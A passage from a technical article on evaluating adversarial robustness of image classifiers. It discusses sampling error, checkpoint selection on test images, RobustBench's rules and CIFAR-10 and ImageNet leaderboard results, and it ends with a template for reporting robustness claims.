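Robust accuracy measured on a small sample of images is unreliable. The tutorial from Croce and colleagues tests Carmon's network on 50 images with two of AutoAttack's components and reports a robust accuracy of 52.0%. The full AutoAttack is stronger, yet the network's robust accuracy against it on all 10,000 test images is higher, at 59.53%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, so its absolute figures are uncertain by almost 2 percentage points.

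Comparisons between two networks are more precise if both use the same images, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. If b of n images fool only the first network and c fool only the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is about √(b + c)/n, so it grows with the number of images on which the networks disagree. The 0.8-point difference between the selected fifth and the full CIFAR-10 data amounts to 80 images. If the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, the 95% margin is about 0.6 points and the difference is probably real. If they disagree on 2,000, the margin is about 0.9 points and chance could explain the difference. Papers rarely report the number of disagreements, although computing it takes no extra attacks.

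The formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changes the result, and the only way to measure this variation is to repeat the training. Ghosh and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without error bars.

Their medical experiment shows how much sampling error can matter. They trained classifiers to detect COVID in chest X-rays and report robust accuracies of 53% with a random tenth of the unlabeled images, 56% with a selected tenth, 57% with a selected fifth and 58% with all of them. The labeled dataset has 852 X-rays, half of them positive, and 20% were set aside for testing. If the figures come from those 170 or so images, each has a margin of error of more than 7 points, and the 3-point advantage of the selected tenth over the random tenth is about five X-rays. A classifier that always gave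 the same answer would score about 50%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether selection helps with medical images.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test images

To avoid robust overfitting, developers save checkpoints during training and report results for the best one. If they choose it using the test images, the reported figure is slightly too high because that checkpoint's lead over the others is partly due to chance.

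Ghosh and colleagues save a checkpoint every 25 epochs and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy, apparently measured on the test images, since their learning curves show test accuracy. A run of 200 epochs gives eight candidates. If all eight were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the best would overstate its accuracy by about 1.4 standard errors, or 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. But the errors are far from independent, because the checkpoints come from one training run and are tested on the same images. In the early-stopping experiment by Rice and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint on the test images instead of held-out ones added only 0.2 points.

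That is small, but as large as the advantage of the selected fifth over early stopping. Tuning other settings on the test images adds to the problem. The selection method has several such settings, including the share of boundary images, and the best values differ between datasets. The group acknowledges that the method needs careful tuning.

### What has to match

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the conditions behind them match. The examples below show how large the effect of each can be:

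| Condition | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Budget and rounding | Using 0.031 instead of 8/255 adds roughly 0.4 points for the published TRADES network, if accuracy falls evenly with the budget |
| Attack | 10.7 points between PGD and AutoAttack on the full SVHN network |
| Test images | A margin of 1 point with 10,000 images, 3 points with 1,000 |
| Extra data | 57.14% without and 65.87% with outside images, for the same WideResNet-70-16 design |
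| Network size | 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% for three sizes trained on the same 100 million generated images |
| Training length and schedule | 50.4% after 100 epochs and 59.8% after 200, with a cosine schedule |
| Choice of checkpoint | About 0.2 points in the experiment by Rice's group |

Extra data and network size each change accuracy by more than 7 points in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results, far more than most new training methods add. A paper that introduces a new loss and also uses a larger network therefore hasn't shown that the loss helps. The figures for training length come from Ghosh and colleagues.

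The 50.4% in the table is low because the cosine schedule was only halfway through and the learning rate was still high. Using a run stopped this early as a baseline would make almost any alternative look good.

### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard removes some of these differences by testing networks in the same way. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves at the usual budgets instead of relying on the developers' figures.

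Croce and colleagues accept only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero.
- The network has no random steps when it classifies an image.
- It doesn't run an optimization loop for each image.

These rules exclude many defenses that make AutoAttack unreliable, including most purification methods. They also exclude defenses that might work, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the ranking. Developers must also have a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers. The leaderboard can temporarily list a network that hasn't been shared, but marks the result as unverified.

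Each leaderboard entry lists two robust accuracies, the AutoAttack result and the lowest figure that any attack known to the maintainers has achieved. The second is the better estimate. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust method on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adaptive attacks put it behind other networks on both datasets, lowering its ImageNet figure from 62.12% to 58.92%. The second figure can still be too high, because it depends on which attacks people submit. The leaderboard still lists AutoAttack's figure for Carmon's network, although AutoAE had found a slightly lower one by 2022.

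A separate column shows a warning flag, which AutoAttack raises when its black-box attack, Square, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level its gradient-based attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added the flag because of the k-Winners-Take-All defense. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, it also marks a defense based on differential equations, whose accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial images made for its underlying network. MeanSparse has no flag, even though AutoAttack overestimated its accuracy by at least 2 points. Many older entries, including TRADES, are listed as "Unknown" in this column.

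The leaderboard ranks all networks together and marks those trained on extra data in a separate column. It usually doesn't count generated images as extra data. Carmon's network is marked for its 500,000 web images, but Bartoldson's is unmarked, even though it trained on 300 million synthetic images according to its note. Notes also identify seven CIFAR-10 entries that use a budget of 0.031. Anyone comparing training methods has to read these notes as well as the ranks.

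### The best results in late 2026

Bartoldson's network still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The best entries from earlier years show how progress has slowed:

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Best known robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 from the web | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 65.87 |
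| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Outside images | 66.56 |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71 |

The record rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 points in the next four years, while the networks and training sets became much larger. It hasn't risen since, although it is still well below the estimated human ceiling of about 90%. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench dates from 2023 and has 42.66% robust accuracy.

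For ImageNet at 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in the model collection from Croce and colleagues is 59.68%, achieved by a Swin-L (a large vision transformer) trained with a method called MIMIR. Its clean accuracy is 78.62%. Another Swin-L is second with 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 tested. The best ImageNet entry in 2020 had 38.14%, and most of the improvement came between then and 2023.

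These rankings may exaggerate the slowdown because they depend on what developers submit. In July 2026, Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024. The ImageNet list also lacks the networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), so its top result of 59.68% may not be the best published one.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the figures are 77.94% and 91.0%. Part of the ImageNet gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

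### A template for robustness claims

A robustness claim can fit in two sentences:

> On *n* test images from *dataset*, *network* has at most *r*% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of up to *ε*, measured with *attack*. Its clean accuracy is *c*%.

"At most" is there because the figure comes from an attack. A certified result would say "at least" and name the verifier. The details that readers need for comparisons can go in a short table, filled in here for the selected-fifth network from Ghosh and colleagues:

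| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset and test images | CIFAR-10, 10,000 test images |
| Budget, unrounded | 0.031 (7.9/255) |
| Attacker's knowledge and goal | White-box, any wrong label |
| Attack | AutoAttack; no adaptive attack reported |
| Robust accuracy | At most 57.8%, ±1.0 points of sampling error |
| Clean accuracy | 88.7% |
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Training data | 50,000 labeled images and 100,000 of 500,000 pseudo-labeled web images |
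| Training | TRADES, 100 epochs of 50,000 images, stepwise schedule |
| Checkpoint | Highest robust accuracy, apparently on the test images |
| Training runs | One reported |
| Closest baseline | Same network and number of epochs with all 500,000 web images: 57.6% |
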